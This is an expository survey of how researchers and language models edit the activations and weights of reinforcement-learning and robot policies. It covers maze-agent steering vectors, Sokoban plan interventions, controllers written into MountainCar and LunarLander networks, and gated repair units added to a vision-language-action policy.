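The paper's analysis of the agent's mistakes suggests why removing a feature would be unlikely to help it. In one failure, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the character was in the air, and the agent steered too far right to avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared. The agent lacked memory, which removing a response can't provide. In another case, the network mistook the crouching character for a buzzsaw, and its value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for a single step, too briefly to affect what the agent did. Projecting out the buzzsaw direction might have prevented this error, but it would also have caused more than 1,200 extra deaths in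 10,000 levels.

Removing a response makes more sense when the response is itself the fault. In work by Takehi and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra subtracted from a small language model a direction that had been causing it to get stuck in loops while reasoning. After the edit, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with the same sampling settings. A similar edit had blinded the CoinRun agent, but here the direction had been doing more harm than good.

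Robot policies may also have features of this kind. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies large robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. It uses sparse autoencoders to identify features more strongly associated with one type of failure, which it calls state hallucination, than with clean successes. This association doesn't show that removing the features would help. A policy that lacks a response needs one added instead, and the edits that have improved game and control agents mostly work by writing a new rule into the network.

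## Redirecting what an agent pursues

The CoinRun edits removed a response to hazards and left the agent heading for the coin. Redirecting an agent requires more, because the edited agent must head for a different destination and still reach it. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, by Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues, describes the most detailed attempt. All of its edits changed activations, not weights. They are still useful for weight editing because they reveal which internal signals steer the agent, and an editor could build some of the edits into the weights.

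### An agent that sometimes ignores the cheese

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the maze agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. The agent receives an image of the whole maze, has no memory, and is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads towards the top right instead.

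Turner's team studied 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at a square they called the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model used three distances to predict the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was near the corner. It was also more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the model accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it.

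### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid, for a total of 32,768 activations. The team moved the cheese around, looked at each channel, and found 11 whose high values moved with it.

To check these labels, they ran the agent in one maze while replacing the values of the 11 channels with values recorded in another. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The second figure should be close to zero if the channels carried only the cheese's location, so they probably carry something else.

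The result is weaker when averaged over all squares. Overwriting the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. The gap may be small because most squares lie in corridors, where the best move is the same wherever the cheese is.

### Setting one activation by hand

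Channel 55's activation is normally about 0.6 where the cheese is and slightly negative elsewhere. The team picked a square and set the single activation at the corresponding grid position to 5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze. The agent often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and aimed the agent at each square in turn. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct action at every step of the shortest path, which makes paths of different lengths comparable. On 13 × 13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they made a smaller change to all 11 channels.

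The score can be much higher than the probability that the agent walks the path without a mistake. Suppose a path has 20 corridor steps, each of which the agent takes correctly with probability 0.95, and one junction, where it turns correctly with probability 0.01. The score is 0.76, but the agent walks the path without a mistake only about once in 280 attempts. The score also leaves out agents that arrive after a detour, so it doesn't determine how often the agent reaches the square.

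Control is strongest near the path from the start to the top-right corner. In a web summary of the paper, Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) plotted the score against distance from that path. It was about 0.9 on the path, below 0.3 at 25 steps away, and around 0.2 beyond that, which is what an agent picking among its five actions at random would score. The edit raised the score at every distance, by up to five times near the path, but it couldn't send the agent to every location the team chose. The average score also fell as mazes got larger.

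### Subtracting the cheese

The team's other edit used a "cheese vector". They ran the network twice with the agent at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and subtracted the second set of 32,768 activations from the first. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the network's activations at every step the agent took. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations from the run without cheese. Elsewhere it may not, because the activations also depend on the agent's position.

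Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. A random vector of similar size made the agent's movements incoherent, so the effect isn't just a result of damaging the agent. But adding the cheese vector did almost nothing.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that the subtraction stops the agent from seeing cheese at one location. That would explain why adding the vector has no effect, since the agent can already see the cheese. If he is right, a vector from one maze should also work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The team found that vectors transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, but not all, the edited agent behaved just as if the cheese weren't there.

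The forum version of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* includes Turner's forecasts about this kind of edit. Early in the project he gave a 70% probability that vector edits would do at least as well as the CoinRun buzzsaw edit. On 4 March 2023 he lowered this to 40% because he realised that buzzsaws move around in the image. Five days later he raised it to 60% because of further results. The paper that followed covered only maze agents, so it doesn't show whether vector edits do at least as well as the buzzsaw edit.

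His reason for lowering the forecast still looks sound. A cheese vector works only near one location, while the CoinRun projection works wherever the buzzsaw is. The cheese vector may remove more of the response where it works, but the results aren't directly comparable because the CoinRun team counted failed levels and the maze team measured a single decision.

Turner did test another forecast, using 14 sibling agents that Langosco's group had trained with the cheese confined to top-right regions of other sizes. In the follow-up post *Maze-solving agents* (2023), he reports having given an 80% probability that the cheese vector would visibly work on at least seven of them. Judging by eye, he found that it worked on 13, though one was doubtful. The remaining agent had trained with the cheese always in the corner square and never went out of its way for cheese.

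### Whether the goal itself changed

A reader of the forum version asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation, when it might only encode where the cheese is. A team member answered that changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location is part of redirecting its cheese-seeking.

The results fit the reader's description better. Raising an activation in channel 55 has much the same effect as putting cheese on the chosen square, and subtracting the cheese vector often has the same effect as hiding the cheese. In both cases, whatever makes the agent approach cheese may be unchanged. The distinction helps predict where the edit will fail. The agent often ignores real cheese far from the top-right corner, and it also tends to ignore an edited location far from its usual route to that corner.

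Turner's post also describes the "top-right vector", a better candidate for an intervention that changes the agent's goal. He altered a maze so that a path led to its extreme top-right corner, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. Adding the difference to the agent's activations made it go to the corner in several mazes where it had been stopping short. When Turner added this vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, both effects appeared. Subtracting the top-right vector did nothing, which he couldn't explain. Because he computed the vector by opening a path, it too may encode the fact that the corner is reachable rather than a stronger pull towards it.

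### Saving an activation edit as a bias

Some activation edits have an exact equivalent in the weights. Let a be the activations at the point of the edit, and suppose the next layer computes Wa + b, where W is its weights and b its biases. Adding the same vector v at every step gives

W(a + v) + b = Wa + (b + Wv)

If a layer computes Wa + b, adding a fixed vector v to its input a always changes its output by Wv. An editor can therefore replace b with b + Wv instead of adding v, and the outputs will be identical for every observation. For example, if a unit computes 2a₁ + a₂ + 0.5 and v is (1, −3), adding v always lowers the total by 1, so changing the bias from 0.5 to −0.5 has the same effect.

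This derivation works only if the next layer uses a directly. In the maze network, the next layer first turns negative activations into zeros. The solution is to add v to the biases of the layer that produces a.

The maze paper notes that its vector edits amount to a "custom bias term". An ordinary convolutional layer has one bias per channel, which applies at every position in the grid. The edited layer would have 128 of these biases, but the vectors contain 32,768 numbers that vary by position. Saving such a vector exactly therefore requires a separate bias for every position, which adds parameters as well as changing existing ones.

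With that addition, an editor could make the top-right vector permanent, since a vector from one maze often works in others. It wouldn't work in every maze, as Turner found that a vector from a small maze drew the agent to the middle of a larger one. An editor could also use a bias to always send the agent towards the same square, by adding about 5.7 to an activation that is usually −0.2. Like the toy policy's run constant, this change would act at every step, whether or not it was wanted.

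The cheese vector depends on where the cheese is. Saving one vector as a bias would make the agent ignore cheese near one location, and might disrupt its behaviour in mazes with the cheese elsewhere. An edit that works for every location needs weights whose effect depends on the observation. The closest weight edit is the CoinRun method, which would stop later layers from using the cheese channels.

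Some activation edits need a second network. *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026) describes a method for groups of robots in which a second policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses a new edit at each step while the original policy stays frozen. A fixed bias could not replace the second policy, because the useful edit depends on the state of the robot, its surroundings and its team.

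### What redundancy means for an editor

The maze paper describes the agent's goal representations as "redundant, distributed". Several channels carry the cheese's location, and no single one is essential. Putting real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than editing all 11 known channels did, so parts of the network that the team hadn't found must also carry some of the information.

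An editor who wants to remove cheese-seeking faces this same problem, which also limited the buzzsaw edit. When Grietzer set channel 55 to zero, cheese-seeking weakened reliably but only slightly. The maze network also has the shortcut connections that Hilton's team removed from their network. If an editor cut only the next layer's weights on a channel, the shortcut would still carry a copy of the channel's values to later layers.

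Redirecting the agent is easier in one respect, because a strong signal in a single channel can be enough. The value of 5.5 is about nine times what real cheese produces in channel 55. But when the maze contains cheese, the other ten channels still mark its true location, and the agent's response depends on how later layers combine the conflicting signals. A weight edit that redirected the agent without suppressing those channels would have the same weakness.

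### Transplanting weights for a new goal

*Searching for Goals* tried to redirect an agent by changing its activations and then its weights. The agent has about 5 million weights and is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It trained with PPO for a billion steps on Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

The study first trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations, to predict which intermediate goal the agent was pursuing. They were accurate, but so were probes given only the raw observation. The agent's surroundings and inventory often make it obvious what it should do next, so a probe can predict the goal even if the agent doesn't represent one. Steering the agent with the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

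The second method fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows. A penalty kept the weights close to their original values. The study then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned one on the new reward, measured over 1,000 episodes. The method also worked for making torches and building bridges across water.

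This is only partly a weight edit in the sense used here, since gradient training found the new values and the editor chose which to keep. Without training, the editor would also have to find the values. The scores measure only the target effect, not how well the altered agents still played the ordinary game.

The study found a separate set of weights for each goal, and no common set of "goal weights" that an editor could redirect to any goal. It interprets the transplants as having strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow. Editing can push an agent built this way towards things it can already do, but the agent may have no component that an editor could set to an arbitrary new goal.

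### Changing plans in Sokoban

An agent that plans ahead might offer a better place to intervene. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban forms internal plans that influence its moves. Unlike the maze agent, this network carries activations from one step to the next.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, changed those plans with probes that read the direction in which a box would move. If h is the activations and p the probe's direction, their edit was

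h′ = h + (p / |p|²) × max(0, α − h·p)

This raises the probe's reading to a chosen level α and adds nothing if the reading is already that high. The amount added depends on h, so no constant bias can reproduce it. The box moved as intended in 49.3% of cases. The intervention tended to fail when the move would leave a box stuck, which lowers this figure. At least one of the three alternative directions worked in 82.5% of cases.

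When the researchers stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. The intervention had changed the plan but not the network's goal of getting the boxes onto the targets. The researchers also suggest that this may have happened because their edit affected only the current square, so activations for other squares still encoded the old plan.

In the 2025 study in which they labelled the network's channels, Taufeeque and colleagues got better results by overwriting channels directly. Overwriting the channels for box movements changed the agent's move in 86.3% of cases, and overwriting the channels that pass the next action to the output changed it in 99.7%. Those output channels hold only the next move, so an editor who uses them has to choose every move and gets no help from the agent's planning.

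The later study also found that the network usually picks the shorter route because the plan for that route connects box and target first. It doesn't directly compare route lengths, although its training reward penalised every step. To test this, the researchers started one level with two partly built plans in the network's memory, one for a 13-step route and one for a 7-step route, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, but it chose the shorter one when they left the longer plan three squares short instead.

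The researchers made two kinds of change to the network's weights. In a level with two equally good routes, the plan with the stronger activations normally suppresses the other within a few steps. In one edit, they zeroed the kernels connecting the channels for pushing a box down and pushing it right, and both plans stayed active. This removed the network's way of choosing between the routes but did not steer it towards either.

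The other change, multiplying the kernels that maintain plans by 1.2, also helped on a family of zigzag levels. The original network solved these only up to 15 × 15, while the edited one solved them up to 25 × 25. On larger levels, its plans still faded. Multiplying all the network's weights, or only the kernels of the channels that store routes, worked less well. The edited network still pushes boxes onto targets, but it can plan over longer distances.

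## Adding a rule by writing it into hidden units

Strengthening the Sokoban network's planning weights worked because the network already had a planning mechanism. When an agent lacks the response it needs, the editor has nothing to strengthen or redirect. The editor can instead add the response by setting the weights of a few hidden units so that together they compute a rule.

### Steps and conjunctions

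The simplest units for this are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write entire policies this way, and describes two building blocks. The first uses two units to test whether a whole-number input f has reached a threshold c:

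step = relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

For a threshold of 3, the units compute relu(f − 2) and relu(f − 3):

| f | relu(f − 2) | relu(f − 3) | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Above the threshold both units grow at the same rate, so the difference stays at 1.

The second building block is a conjunction, which needs only one unit in the next layer. If g₁ and g₂ are steps, relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1, and 0 otherwise. For n steps, the editor adds them and subtracts n − 1.

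The rule "if f₁ ≥ 3 and f₂ ≥ 2, choose action a" therefore takes four units in the first hidden layer, one in the second, and a large weight from the second-layer unit to the logit for a. In the state (4, 2), both steps are 1, so the second-layer unit outputs 1. In the state (4, 1), it outputs relu(1 + 0 − 1) = 0.

Suppose an editor adds this rule to a trained network in which the logit for a is never more than 8 below the highest one. A weight of 10 then guarantees that a has the highest logit whenever the rule applies. When the rule doesn't apply, the last unit adds exactly 0 to the logit for a. The editor can predict both results without running the agent. But the rule needs five units, and if the editor takes over units that were in use, the network loses whatever they contributed.

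The step is exact only for whole numbers. At f = 2.6 it gives 0.6, so the rule is partly on. Multiplying f − c by 10 inside both units narrows the ramp to the range from 2.9 to 3, but inputs within that range still get intermediate values.

### A rule for MountainCar

The networks that Kundu asked Claude Opus 5.5 to repair use tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and take inputs that are not whole numbers. In MountainCar, the network takes the car's position and velocity as input and can push left, do nothing or push right. A push changes the velocity by 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025, so a car that only pushes right can't climb the hill. A car that always pushes in the direction it is moving gains energy on every swing and eventually gets to the top.

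All five of Claude's edits wrote this rule into the network with the same chain of units, although one used a factor of 10,000 where the others used 1,000:

first unit: u = tanh(1000v)

second unit: s = tanh(10u)

logits for left, nothing and right: −ks, 0 and +ks

Here v is the velocity and k is a large constant. The first unit detects the direction of motion. It needs the factor of 1,000 because the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, and tanh(0.003) is only 0.003. The gain of 10 in the second unit pushes the signal closer to −1 or 1.

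| Velocity | First unit | Second unit | Logits (left, nothing, right) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.995 | 1.000 | −k, 0, k | Push right |
| 0.0001 | 0.100 | 0.760 | −0.76k, 0, 0.76k | Push right |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Tie |
| −0.003 | −0.995 | −1.000 | k, 0, −k | Push left |

Unlike the ReLU rule, this rule determines the action at nearly every step, because its signal is close to −1 or 1 whenever the car is moving.

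### Five attempts at each of two failing policies

Kundu's repair experiment, from November 2026, used two PPO policies that failed all 1,024 test episodes. Kundu caused both failures on purpose. Ordinary PPO training on MountainCar produced a policy that chose actions almost at random, which left nothing to diagnose, so Kundu retrained it with a reward for moving right at each step. It learned to push right all the time. The other policy controls a simulated moon lander in LunarLander. Its training reward penalized coming to rest as much as crashing but did not penalize hovering, and it learned to hover until time ran out.

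Claude didn't know about these rewards. It received the task's documentation and source code, the weights, and a recording of one failed episode. It had to reply with a diagnosis and a list of new weights, without using tools or testing its edits. Kundu collected five replies for each policy and ran every edited network for 1,024 episodes, in which the network always took the action with the highest logit.

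| Task | Success before | Success after each edit | Hand-coded controller | Weights changed by the best edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0% | 99.9% (four edits), 100% | 100% | 1.5% |
| LunarLander | 0% | 67.7%, 72.7%, 84.9%, 85.0%, 85.6% | 80.3% | 19.2% |

Success in LunarLander means coming to rest between two flags. The best edit landed somewhere in 94.9% of episodes.

The best MountainCar edit left the trained units connected and gave the new rule a margin of 100 over them in the logits. The other four edits disconnected 63 of the last 64 hidden units. Each unit has three outgoing weights, so this changed 189 of the network's 4,547 weights, or 4.2%. That accounts for nearly all the difference between the best edit, which changed 1.5% of the weights, and the median edit, which changed 5.8%.

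When the car is at rest, the rule's signal is zero, so something else has to determine the action. In the best edit, the trained units presumably do this, which would explain why Kundu found that only this edit pushes right from rest. In the other four, Claude set the output biases so that the car starts by going left.

### The car that backed into the wall

Claude had noticed the leftward start and called it "a good opening". Backing up first was unnecessary, and Kundu estimates that it adds about 11 steps on average. From one of the 1,024 starting positions, the car reversed into the wall at the left edge of the track, lost all its speed, and then ran out of time. The four edits behave almost identically and have the same score, so this is better counted as one failure than as four.

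The failure is a side effect that Claude didn't predict. The edit was supposed to make the car build up momentum, but it also changed how the car sets off. The push in every state can be predicted from the edited weights, since it depends only on the sign of the velocity and a fixed choice at rest. Predicting where those pushes would take the car from every starting position also requires working through the physics of the track, including the wall.

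A readable rule makes the agent's next action easy to predict, but it can't guarantee the outcome of an episode, which also depends on the environment. The error here was rare enough that a test of 100 episodes would probably have missed it.

### Copying a longer rule into the lander

The lander needs a more complicated rule. Its network receives eight numbers: the lander's horizontal and vertical position and speed, its tilt, its rate of rotation, and whether each of its two legs is touching the ground. Gymnasium, the software library that supplies the task, includes a hand-coded controller for it. All five of Claude's edits rebuilt that controller inside the network. The prompt contained only a one-line pointer to the controller, so Claude had to recall the details.

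The controller first calculates how much the lander should turn, A, and how much it should slow its fall, H. A series of if/else statements then picks an engine. Claude replaced these statements with four logits:

| Do nothing | Left engine | Main engine | Right engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A | H | −A |

The agent reproduces the controller's choice as long as it always takes the action with the highest logit. If A is 0.20 and H is 0.10, the left engine fires. If A is 0.02 and H is 0.03, neither exceeds 0.05, so the lander does nothing. If the agent instead sampled its action from the softmax probabilities, it would fire the left engine only about 29% of the time in the first example, unless the editor also multiplied all four logits by a large number.

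Tanh units can compute A and H because they behave differently at different gains. With a large gain, as in MountainCar, a unit acts as a switch. With a small gain, its output is almost equal to its input once scaled back up. For an input of 0.5, 10 × tanh(0.1 × 0.5) is 0.4996. Claude used low-gain units to carry quantities through the layers and high-gain units to switch parts of the calculation when a leg touched the ground. It computed the distance from the landing pad, regardless of side, by adding up switches that turn on one after another as the lander moves away.

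Some of these pieces are only approximate. The original controller's target tilt is 0.5x + vₓ, limited to 0.4 in either direction, where x is the horizontal position and vₓ the horizontal speed. Claude used tanh(1.25x + 2.5vₓ), which, multiplied by 0.4, nearly matches the original for small tilts and levels off at the same limit, but gives smaller tilts in between. When 0.5x + vₓ equals 0.4, for example, the copy's target is 0.30.

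The edited networks chose the same action as the original controller in 86–90% of the states they visited. Kundu found that disagreements where actions were nearly tied helped more often than they hurt. Three of the five edited networks landed between the flags more often than the original controller, and the other two did so less often. An editor who assumed the copies were faithful would have forecast a landing rate of about 80% for all five. The actual rates ranged from 13 percentage points below that to five above it, so reading the intended rule was not enough to predict how well each network would land.

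### A path that switches off after the ramp

The repair that started the recent wave of interest kept more of the trained network. Takehi and colleagues used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to drive a car in the physics simulator Kinetix, but the car would run into a ramp and stall. GPT-6 Astra received the policy's 171,664 weights and changed about 6,000 of them (3.5%) in a single reply. With the edited policy, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

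Kundu describes the edit as adding a separate path through a few units in each layer. This path gets the car over the ramp and then switches off, and the trained network drives the rest of the way. If the path's output is exactly zero after the ramp, the edited network will choose the same action there as the original would in the same state. The success rate doesn't test this, because a car could reach its goal while driving quite differently.

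In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 5.5, which solved the task by changing only 387 weights. They conclude that its edit is more targeted and easier to inspect. It probably is easier to inspect, but changing few weights doesn't make an edit targeted, as the best MountainCar edit showed. How targeted an edit is depends on how often the added path determines the action, and in which situations.

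### Repair or replacement

Kundu calls the MountainCar and LunarLander edits "grafted controllers, not repairs". Nine of the ten switched off the trained units and put a known controller in their place, and the tenth overrode them. The description seems to fit the nine, because each should have produced the same agent if Claude had applied it to a network of the same shape with random weights. The Kinetix edit would not have, because the car needs a trained network to take over after the ramp.

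The edits still required skill, because Claude had to translate a controller into tanh units correctly without running anything. Its diagnoses were also correct, though limited. It recognised that the car's engine was too weak to climb directly and that the lander was regulating its speed but responded little to its height. But the new controllers made little use of these diagnoses. Someone who knew the task and the network's layout could have written the controllers without looking at the trained weights.

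Replacing the MountainCar policy lost nothing useful, because it always pushed right. The lander, however, had learned to control its vertical speed. Kundu measured how the main engine's lead over the other actions depended on the lander's motion along one recorded episode. The lead fell by 27.7 for each unit of upward speed but by only 2.0 for each unit of height, so the lander held its vertical speed near zero at almost any height.

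These figures suggest a much smaller edit that would build on what the agent learned in training. Lowering the main engine's bias by 2.8 would shift the balance from a speed of zero to a descent of about 0.1 (2.8 / 27.7), which should make the lander sink slowly instead of hovering. Nobody has reported trying this. The lander might miss the flags or keep firing its engines on the ground, and would then need further changes.

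Repairs of this kind may be harder for a language model than replacements. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026) tested a midsize open model on networks of 1,218 weights that play repeated games. When the model only had to state a policy, which a program then compiled into weights, the result was optimal in all 20 cases. When Crayton altered a working network's output in one place, the model repaired it in 4 of 18 cases. Its median patch covered one of the two entries that needed changing. A stronger model might do better, but the gap suggests that success at installing a known controller is weak evidence of the ability to fix a learned one.

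Language models don't always choose replacement. Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, asked GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to repair the same 253-weight network, which steered a simulated tractor along a path. The network had been trained with PPO for a tractor with faster steering, and on the new one it failed on 352 of 512 test paths. Each language model could test up to 25 proposals in simulation.

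Astra multiplied groups of weights by chosen factors, changing 144 weights and keeping the part of the network that looks ahead along the path. Fable set 227 weights to zero and wrote its own controller into the rest, describing the result as a "complete hand redesign". Astra's network then failed on none of the test paths, and Fable's failed on one. Oksanen ran only one session per model, which is too few to tell which approach works better. The results do show that a learned controller can be repaired by editing, and that one can't tell which kind of edit was made from success on the task alone.

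Oksanen argues that the person specifying the edit should decide whether to keep or replace the trained network, because otherwise the choice is left to the language model. Anyone who wants to change one behaviour and leave the rest alone has to keep the network. Replacing it can fix a policy that only has to reach a flag or follow a path, but if the policy has many other skills, replacement would delete them along with the fault.

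### Controllers written from nothing

Oksanen also had both language models write the steering network from scratch, starting with every weight at zero. This goes beyond editing, but it shows that the same constructions can produce a whole policy. In simulation, Astra's new network strayed from the path by an average of 4.9 cm, compared with 7.8 cm for the trained network it had repaired. Oksanen suggests that a blank network may be easier to work with because a trained one is hard to read.

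On 12 November 2026, a real tractor drove a 2.8 km path on a sloping field near Munich, switching between eight controllers, including both networks written from zeros and both repairs. Nobody had to intervene. The errors were larger than in simulation. The four networks from language models had average errors of 19.8 to 27.8 cm, compared with 18.5 cm for a standard hand-designed method and 12.6 cm for the best network trained with PPO. All eight controllers drifted with the slope, so the field probably caused much of the error.

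Written networks can be unusually easy to predict. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) studied a network that Astra had written for the game Breakout, with only 815 nonzero weights out of 20,486. Two units track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Two language models independently translated the weights back into ordinary code without running the network. Both programs chose the same action as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

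The size of the weights helps explain this. Astra's decision units have weights of 200 to 1,000 and always switch fully on or off, so the translated code matches the network even on boards that could never occur in the game. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a Breakout network that uses weights of about 3 in the same role, and its units can be partly on. An exact translation of that network into rules holds only for boards that can occur. Large weights therefore help make an added rule predictable, but they also make it more likely to overpower the rest of the network.

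This approach depends on someone being able to state the rule. People can easily describe how to steer a paddle towards a ball, but not how to recognise a handwritten digit. When Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier without seeing any images, its networks averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and a trained network of the same design gets 96.7%. Astra's networks did well on 0s and 1s, whose shapes are easy to describe, but recognised only about a fifth of the 9s.

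## Correcting a recurring failure with a unit that acts only when needed

A robot that hits a block with a hammer has to find both in a camera image and coordinate its joints, and nobody can write that down as a short rule. But if the robot usually succeeds and keeps failing in one recognisable way, an editor can correct that failure without a rule for the whole task by adding a gated unit. This is a hidden unit that stays off until the network is in the situation where the robot fails, and then adds a correction to the movement.

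The largest tests of gated units used vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These policies learned mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

In *Weight-Space Programming for Targeted Repair of Robot Foundation Models*, Coelho and Solowjow (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write gated units into π0.5, a policy with 3.35 billion weights from the company Physical Intelligence. They credit an edit from earlier in November 2026, in which Stranghöner and colleagues wrote controllers into unused units of robot policies. Those policies were trained by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. Coelho and Solowjow describe the controllers' output as depending on the robot's state.

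### Building a gated unit

The editor first runs the policy many times and records one layer's activations when the robot is stuck and when it is working normally. Suppose the layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂. They average (3, 1) while a gripper hovers above a bell without pressing it, and (1, 2) during a normal approach. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the direction (2, −1), so 2a₁ − a₂ measures how much the current state resembles hovering.

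Individual moments vary around these averages, so the editor also needs a threshold. If normal moments never score above 2 and hovering ones never score below 4, a threshold of 3 separates them:

unit = relu(2a₁ − a₂ − 3)

The unit's incoming weights now detect when a correction is needed, and its outgoing weights apply it. Here, a single outgoing weight of −0.5 on the gripper's height, in centimetres, lowers the gripper whenever the unit is on.

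| Situation | Activations | Score | Unit | Change in height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hovering | (3, 1) | 5 | 2 | −1 cm |
| Least obvious hovering | (2.5, 1) | 4 | 1 | −0.5 cm |
| Normal approach most like hovering | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical normal approach | (1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) analysed a related edit, which GPT-6 Astra made to a small language model to stop it looping. They showed that the edit pushes the activations in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, and they describe it as context-dependent steering. This kind of edit has no threshold below which it is off. Without its threshold, the bell unit would lower the gripper by 1 cm in the third row of the table, where nothing is wrong. If an editor saved a vector as a bias, as they could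 with the maze agent's top-right vector, it would push equally hard in all four rows.

The editor also has to choose which unit to overwrite. The best candidates are near-silent units, whose activation is almost always close to zero, because removing them barely affects the network. Finally, the editor replays recordings of normal behaviour through the edited network and checks that the movements hardly change.

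Two edits in *Distilling Instructions into Weights* show how much can depend on the gate. The robot was supposed to carry a cube to a bowl, but let go too early. An ungated edit changed the policy's output layer to favour closing the gripper. The robot then closed its gripper in the first batch of movements in 94% of episodes and completed the task in none of 64. The unedited policy completed it in 5. A gated edit to the same layer, written by Claude Opus using negative examples, succeeded in 30.

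### Two units for each repair

Coelho and Solowjow tested their edits on a two-armed robot in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. The policy observes the scene, plans its next 50 movements, carries them out, then observes again. Claude could run the policy, record activations, change weights and test the result, but it couldn't train anything. It examined only selected parts of the network because the whole was too large for it to read.

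Claude identified each failure from the simulator's exact measurements, then searched for a pattern that marked it in the action expert, the part of π0.5 that produces movements. Of the action expert's 73,728 hidden units, only six were almost never active on the tasks checked, all of them in the last layer. Each repair overwrote two of these units, one for each arm.

Each unit in this network computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes one through a function that is near zero for most negative numbers, and multiplies the result by the other. Each sum uses 1,024 incoming weights, and the unit also has 1,024 outgoing weights, so two units have 6,144 weights in total. This matches Coelho and Solowjow's figure of about 6,000 changed weights, or 0.0002% of the policy.

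The shortage of near-silent units limits how many repairs an editor can make this way. Each repair takes two units, so the six are enough for three repairs, and a fourth would have to displace units that are in use. A unit that is silent on a handful of tasks may be active on others. Coelho and Solowjow tested each edit only on the task it was written for, so their results don't show whether the hammer repair makes the robot worse at other tasks.

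### Five attempted repairs

Four of the repairs started from the general RoboTwin version of π0.5. The fifth, for putting objects into a basket, started from a copy already fine-tuned on that task for 30,000 steps, and used two near-silent units in that copy's last layer. Claude developed each edit on one set of scenes and confirmed it on another. After that, the edit could not change, and on new scenes it had to reach a pass mark set in advance.

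In the table, a fixed scene is one where only the edited policy succeeded, and a broken scene is one where only the unedited policy did.

| Task | Recurring failure | Success before | Success after | Fixed | Broken | New scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a block with a hammer | Strike misses by 2–4.5 cm, robot freezes | 56.5% | 70.5% | 41 | 13 | 200 |
| Press a bell | Gripper hovers above the bell | 87.3% | 96.7% | 29 | 1 | 300 |
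| Put objects in a basket | Gripper closes beside the object | 67.7% | 84.4% | 121 | 37 | 505 |

An edit that made no overall difference would fix about as many scenes as it broke, so all three results are clear improvements. The basket result also shows that an agent can still have a correctable fault on a task after ordinary fine-tuning.

The hammer edit was meant to nudge the hammer towards the block after a miss, and it seems to have acted when it was supposed to. The robot recovered from 48% of misses after the edit, up from 22% before. If nearly all failures began with a missed strike, the 87 failures before the edit (78% of misses) imply about 112 misses, and the 59 failures after it (52%) imply about 113. On that assumption, the edit did not affect the first strike and improved only the recovery from a miss. The first three versions of the edit either barely changed the robot's movements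 or caused new misses, and the fourth produced these results.

The bell edit reduced total failures by 28, but hovering failures, which it was meant to fix, fell by only nine, from 11 to 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from scenes that the researchers hadn't counted as hovering, which the diagnosis behind the edit doesn't explain.

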